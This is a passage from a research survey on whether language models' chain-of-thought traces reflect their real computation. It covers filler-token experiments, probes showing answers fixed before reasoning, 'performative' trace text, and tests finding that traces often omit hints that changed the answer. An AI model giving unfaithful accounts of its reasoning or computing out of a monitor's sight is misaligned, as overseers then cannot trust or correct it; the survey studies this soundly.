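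| Effective computation was high | Removing even a modest part of the network changes the prediction | A small subgraph or a shallow predictor gives the same distribution |
| That computation was reasoning | The model derives intermediate results and uses them, including on new problems | Changing the intermediate results leaves the answer the same, or the model succeeds only on problems it has memorised |
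| The written trace reports the reasoning | The trace contains the steps and influences that determined the answer | A hint changes the answer but the trace omits it, or the answer was fixed before the steps that supposedly lead to it |

The studies below do not share a definition of reasoning, and the table uses a modest one. By that definition, a model is reasoning if it solves "42 + 20 - 15" by first working out 62 and then subtracting 15, but not if it has memorised the whole sum. The entropy when it writes "47" may be the same in both cases.

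No claim on the list guarantees the next. Even a model that derives an answer by one route can write out another.

### Work at tokens without content

Filler tokens are the clearest test of whether a model can do useful computation at a position where the token is uninformative. Researchers put the same sequence, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between every question and its answer, and do not let the model write any reasoning. After a few examples in this format, the model should be nearly certain of each filler token, so the entropy there should be close to zero.

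Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount in *Reading Between the Dots* that Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced chains of thought with filler dots in commercial models and saw no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later found that newer models benefit without such training. On questions that require three linked facts, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 34 percent.

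Two studies from 2026 extend this to more models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for DeepSeek and Kimi come from Brauer and colleagues, and the rest come from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026).

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Recall a fact and add a number | 54 | 72 |
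| DeepSeek V3 | Add two recalled facts | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | System of equations | 31 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five to seven nested operations | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Five to seven nested operations | 51.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 30.9 |
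| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The benefit is common but not universal, and it depends on the filler. A counting sequence did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but some other sequences did. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it already scored 99.8 percent on nested operations and 98.5 percent on multiplication. The largest reported gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested operations, is the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues could not insert the filler into that model's response themselves, and they warn of selection effects. The margins of error suggest that its score with filler is based on about a twelfth as many answers as Opus 4.5's.

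A gain in accuracy doesn't show what happens at the dots, so Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to look for intermediate results, counting only number tokens. One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). In DeepSeek V3, the first fact in such questions was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had apparently recalled the facts but failed to add them.

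The researchers then tested whether the model uses what it stores at the filler positions. They ran 500 pairs of questions. In one such pair, the first question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the second might ask the same about someone who died at 60, which gives 153. They copied the cached keys and values from one run into the other, at the filler positions only. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of pairs. The dots are identical in both runs, so the text at those positions can't explain the change. In a similar test with equations, copying changed the answer in 35 percent of pairs, but to the other question's answer in only 6 percent. The model therefore seems to combine what it stored at the dots with what it reads from the question.

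This is fairly good evidence of reasoning in the modest sense, though only over one or two steps. The computation also resembles ordinary processing more than a written derivation. In the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately. When the model wrote its steps out, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

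However, a model given more token positions does not always do more work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B solve multiplications without worked examples and blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text. The filler still improved the results, so the gain cannot have come from computation on the particular numbers at those positions. They suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes attention or where the answer falls in the text. But Brauer and colleagues found no gain in their tasks from filler placed before the question, where it also cannot draw on the question. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results can be right. Researchers need to run tests like these before treating an improvement from extra tokens as evidence of extra work on the problem.

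Filler creates a problem for these measures that better calibration would not solve. Entropy, MTD and computation density all concern the prediction of the next dot, so all three could be close to zero at a position that stores the 74 the answer depends on. DTR might be higher, because a number that dominates the middle layers would keep the dot from dominating until a later layer, but neither study calculated DTR.

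### Decisions before the first word

Models can also store a decision at the end of a prompt, before they write anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tested this with reasoning models that could call an external tool. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would call the tool. From the state just before the first reasoning token, the probes were right more than 90 percent of the time for two models on two benchmarks.

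A probe could do well here just by recognising requests that plainly need a tool, so the steering experiment is more informative. The researchers built steering vectors from the early states and added them to the model's activations to make a tool call more or less likely. They conclude that the decision is present before the reasoning begins and that changing the early activations can influence it. But the probes became less accurate once the reasoning began, with a dip about 5 percent of the way through. The early decision may have been provisional, or the new text may have made it harder for the probes to detect.

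Other decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that had to choose whether to act or abstain, at four points in its chain of thought. Three quarters of the way through, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 for a classifier that used only the text. At the end it rose to 0.976, but this value is hard to interpret because a probe placed after an explanation may only detect what the explanation says.

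### Answers that settle before the trace ends

If a model has settled on its answer early, the steps that follow can't be how it first reached it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, many of which need only recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's eventual answer in three ways:

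- An *attention probe* combined the internal states from all the text so far. Probes that used a single token's state performed close to chance.
- *Forced answering* cut the trace short and made the model choose an option.
- A *monitor*, another language model, read the text so far and reported which answer the trace had reached, or that it had not reached one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from near the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the monitor improved over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much smaller in that model.

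Boppana and colleagues use the term *performative* for text that a model writes after settling on an answer early. In one trace about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90 percent from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, the model kept 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

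"Performative" may be too strong for some of these traces, since checking an answer is useful even when it usually confirms the answer. In another of their examples, which asks for the output of a line of Python code, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that would be right for an older version of the language. At step 38, the model identified the language as Python 3 and changed its answer. Stopping the trace when the probe reached 90 percent would have prevented that correction. The monitor could also decline to answer, and the researchers wanted to keep it from solving the question itself, so some of the gap at the start comes from the design.

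The study is also relevant to words such as "wait", which often have high entropy. The monitor marked every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. There were 0.045 of these turning points per reasoning step in ordinary MMLU traces, and 0.020 in traces where the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. The researchers say that turning points occur almost exclusively where confidence shifts, but by these figures they are still about half as common when confidence stays high. Their timing was even less reliable. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations became more likely after a shift in confidence on MMLU but not on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS-120B the turning points tended to come before the shifts. A written "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model was changing its answer at that token.

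### What an answer probe detects

A probe that successfully predicts a model's final answer may be detecting only the next word, not a decision. When a model discusses several candidates, its internal state just before it writes a name has to contain the information needed to write that name. If that name is also the final answer, the probe can appear to have detected a decision.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would name next and another to predict its final answer. They applied both just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only traces that had not yet named the right one. On artificial logic puzzles, the next-candidate probe for Qwen3.5-4B was right 96.6 percent of the time, against 23.4 percent for guessing. The final-answer probe was right only 22.1 percent of the time, against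 18.6 percent for guessing. It still could not identify the answer sixteen tokens before the model stated it in its conclusion, but one token before, it was right 85.7 percent of the time.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the result reversed. In Qwen3-8B, a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer 62.8 points above the baseline, compared with 23.0 points for the next option the model would mention. The final answer was already readable 40.2 points above the baseline before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, the probe usually found the model's answer rather than the correct one. These results support the finding that answers to such questions are often present early. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe together, so their results don't show which change caused the reversal.

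On the logic puzzles, they also replaced Qwen3.5-4B's internal state at one layer, just before it named one candidate, with the state from just before it named another. The model then wrote the other name in 70 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, about the same as without any intervention. The name the model writes next can therefore have almost no effect on its final answer. The test was exploratory, and they do not treat it as proof that the replaced state had no effect on the answer.

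### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by giving a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and 8 of those 40 traces mention it, for a disclosure rate of 20 percent. The other 32 traces may contain a tidy derivation of an answer that the model would not have given without the hint.

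Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which models disclosed the hint was often below 20 percent, though considerably higher in some settings. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had found similar omissions when the worked examples in a prompt were biased, and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found after-the-fact justifications in responses to ordinary prompts with no planted bias.

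These experiments are evidence that a trace doesn't always report everything that determined an answer, but they don't show that the trace has no effect on the answer. The title of Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, makes this distinction. A model can depend on its trace and still give a misleading account of why it answered as it did.

Some researchers object to calling traces reasoning at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study co-authored by Weiyan Shi in which deleting half of a trace hardly reduced performance. It also describes a position paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group that urges researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as thoughts. Two other findings support their objection. Filler can raise accuracy without any meaningful text, and a model can write steps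 after it has apparently settled on an answer. The deletion result is weaker evidence because long traces repeat themselves and models can copy a stated answer, as the pruning experiments showed.

There is also good evidence that some written steps help the model reach its answer, such as Zhu and colleagues' experiments with multiplication. Boppana and colleagues found little sign of an early answer when DeepSeek-R1 worked on GPQA questions. The difference would be explained by an argument from Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Brauer and colleagues, that a model has difficulty hiding its steps from a reader when it can't solve the task without writing them down. A trace is therefore more likely to contain the reasoning when the model fails without it. Researchers can check whether the model fails by removing the trace and asking again.

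### The comparison with human effort

Some of the best evidence that traces reflect effort comes from comparing models with people. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, compares the time people needed to solve problems with the number of tokens reasoning models wrote. Longer traces predicted longer human response times, both within a type of problem and between types. The version published in 2025 covered seven types, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids were the most.

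Question length could produce part of such a match, since people take longer to read long questions and models may write more in response to them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* therefore controlled for length. Its 120 participants chose the better of two explanations for a short sequence of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and "they had to make it seem like part of the act", and the better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. A model might learn that certain kinds of syllogism are hard and write more for them, but the form of these questions doesn't show how hard they are.

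After the adjustment for length, trace length and response time correlated at 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.327 for DeepSeek-R1. Trace length for GPT-OSS-120B explained 30 percent of the remaining variation in response times, or 35 percent of what any model could explain given the noise in the human data. People and models also struggled with the same items. People chose the right explanation 82.5 percent of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent on items it got wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging 25 traces per item raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single trace may understate the match.

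Defenders of the comparison can say that nobody trained the models to match human response times, that the match holds across many tasks, and that it remains after controlling for the most obvious alternative explanation. Their case also doesn't require the traces to be faithful, as De Varda and colleagues argued in a reply to Yueqing Hu (2026), who had asked whether long traces show a cognitive cost or only performative scaffolding. Even if every line of a trace were inaccurate, traces could still be longer for harder problems.

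The critics can accept the correlation but dispute its explanation. A person adding up a column of figures and a printer printing it both take longer if the column is longer, but only the person is adding. Problems can differ in many such ways besides length, including how many possibilities there are to mention. Shared errors may also come from the questions themselves. If people do no better than chance on a question, it may be ambiguous, and ambiguity could slow people down and lengthen traces for unrelated reasons. Dujmović (2026) and Vankov and colleagues (2026) therefore doubt that the match shows any shared mechanism.

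Their objection follows from a more general principle. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, including several of the same critics, argued that comparisons between neural networks and people often neglect severe testing. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw in it. A correlation between two measures of difficulty is a severe test of the claim that trace length is unrelated to difficulty, but a weak test of the claim that models and people solve the problems in a similar way, because many different ways of solving them would produce the same correlation.

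When asked to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, produced a correlation of 0.197 in the abductive study, and the difference from DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning budget does not change how well its trace lengths match human effort. It also calls the number of tokens a coarse measure of computation and suggests that layer depth per token, as in DTR, may be better. This has not yet been tested, and because DTR depends on confidence, a test would need careful controls.

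De Varda and Fedorenko note that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and they think the actual computation probably is not in language. The evidence therefore supports trace length as a rough indicator of how demanding a problem is. It provides little information about individual tokens, because a long trace can consist mostly of easy ones.

According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when the entropy of their possible responses is higher. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* tested this with Centaur, a language model adapted to data from psychology experiments. Entropies calculated from Centaur's predictions accounted for 87 percent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75 percent for Llama and 77 percent for conventional cognitive models. These percentages come from mixed-effects models.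 As is usual for this statistic, stable differences between people or experiments probably raise all three.

The entropy in Hick's law is over the responses a person can choose from, such as pressing one of two buttons. It is closer to semantic entropy than to the entropy of a word in a trace. Like surprisal theory, the law describes people and does not support a link between token entropy and computation in models.

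### Controls for a claim about one token

Suppose DTR or MTD is high at the first "62" in "42 + 20 = 62, 62 - 15 = 47", and a researcher wants to claim that the model was reasoning there. The second "62" is a useful comparison because the model can copy it. The two have the same token frequency, which matters because computation density was lower for common words. But the second "62" comes later, and density also changed with position in some models. To rule out an effect of position, the researcher would need many traces in which derived and copied numbers occur equally early.

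The compared tokens should also be matched on *loss*. If the model is less certain of the derived number than of the copied one, a difference in MTD or DTR may reflect only that uncertainty. The tokens should have similar entropy as well as similar surprisal, because two predictions can assign the same probability to the token that appeared but different probabilities to the others.

To separate derivation from memory, a researcher could compare familiar calculations, such as 12 × 12 = 144, with newly generated ones that the model gets right with the same confidence. A measure of derivation should be higher for the new calculations. If it is equally high for both, it may reflect something about numbers in general, or the model may be working out the familiar calculations too. A model may also have memorised the form of a solution without the result, so the test should include problems that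 require a different sequence of steps.

These comparisons can rule out simpler explanations, but only an *intervention* can show that the model uses the result. A researcher could take the internal state at the first equals sign in a trace that begins "42 + 30 =" and insert it into the original trace. If the model then writes 72 and ends with 57 instead of 47, the state contained the sum. Han and colleagues point out that this kind of test is weak because the state just before a token has to contain what the model needs to write that token, so success is almost guaranteed. The final answer may also change only because the model reads the 72 it has written.

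The comma after the sum is a better place to intervene because it is the same in both traces. The researcher would leave the written "62" unchanged and swap only the cached keys and values at the comma, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. If the final answer moves towards 57, the comma held a result that the model used later, even if the comma's entropy was low. If the answer stays at 47, the model may be relying on the written number, or the swap may have been too weak to change the answer.

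Han and colleagues show how to guard against the last possibility. They repeated their exchange with states from random positions, states from another mention of the same candidate, and noise of equal size. They also tried steering the model at the point where it writes its answer, where an effective method should have changed the answer. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it. To test their probes, they added a weak artificial signal for the right answer to the internal states. They checked that the probe could find this signal before interpreting its failure to find a natural one.
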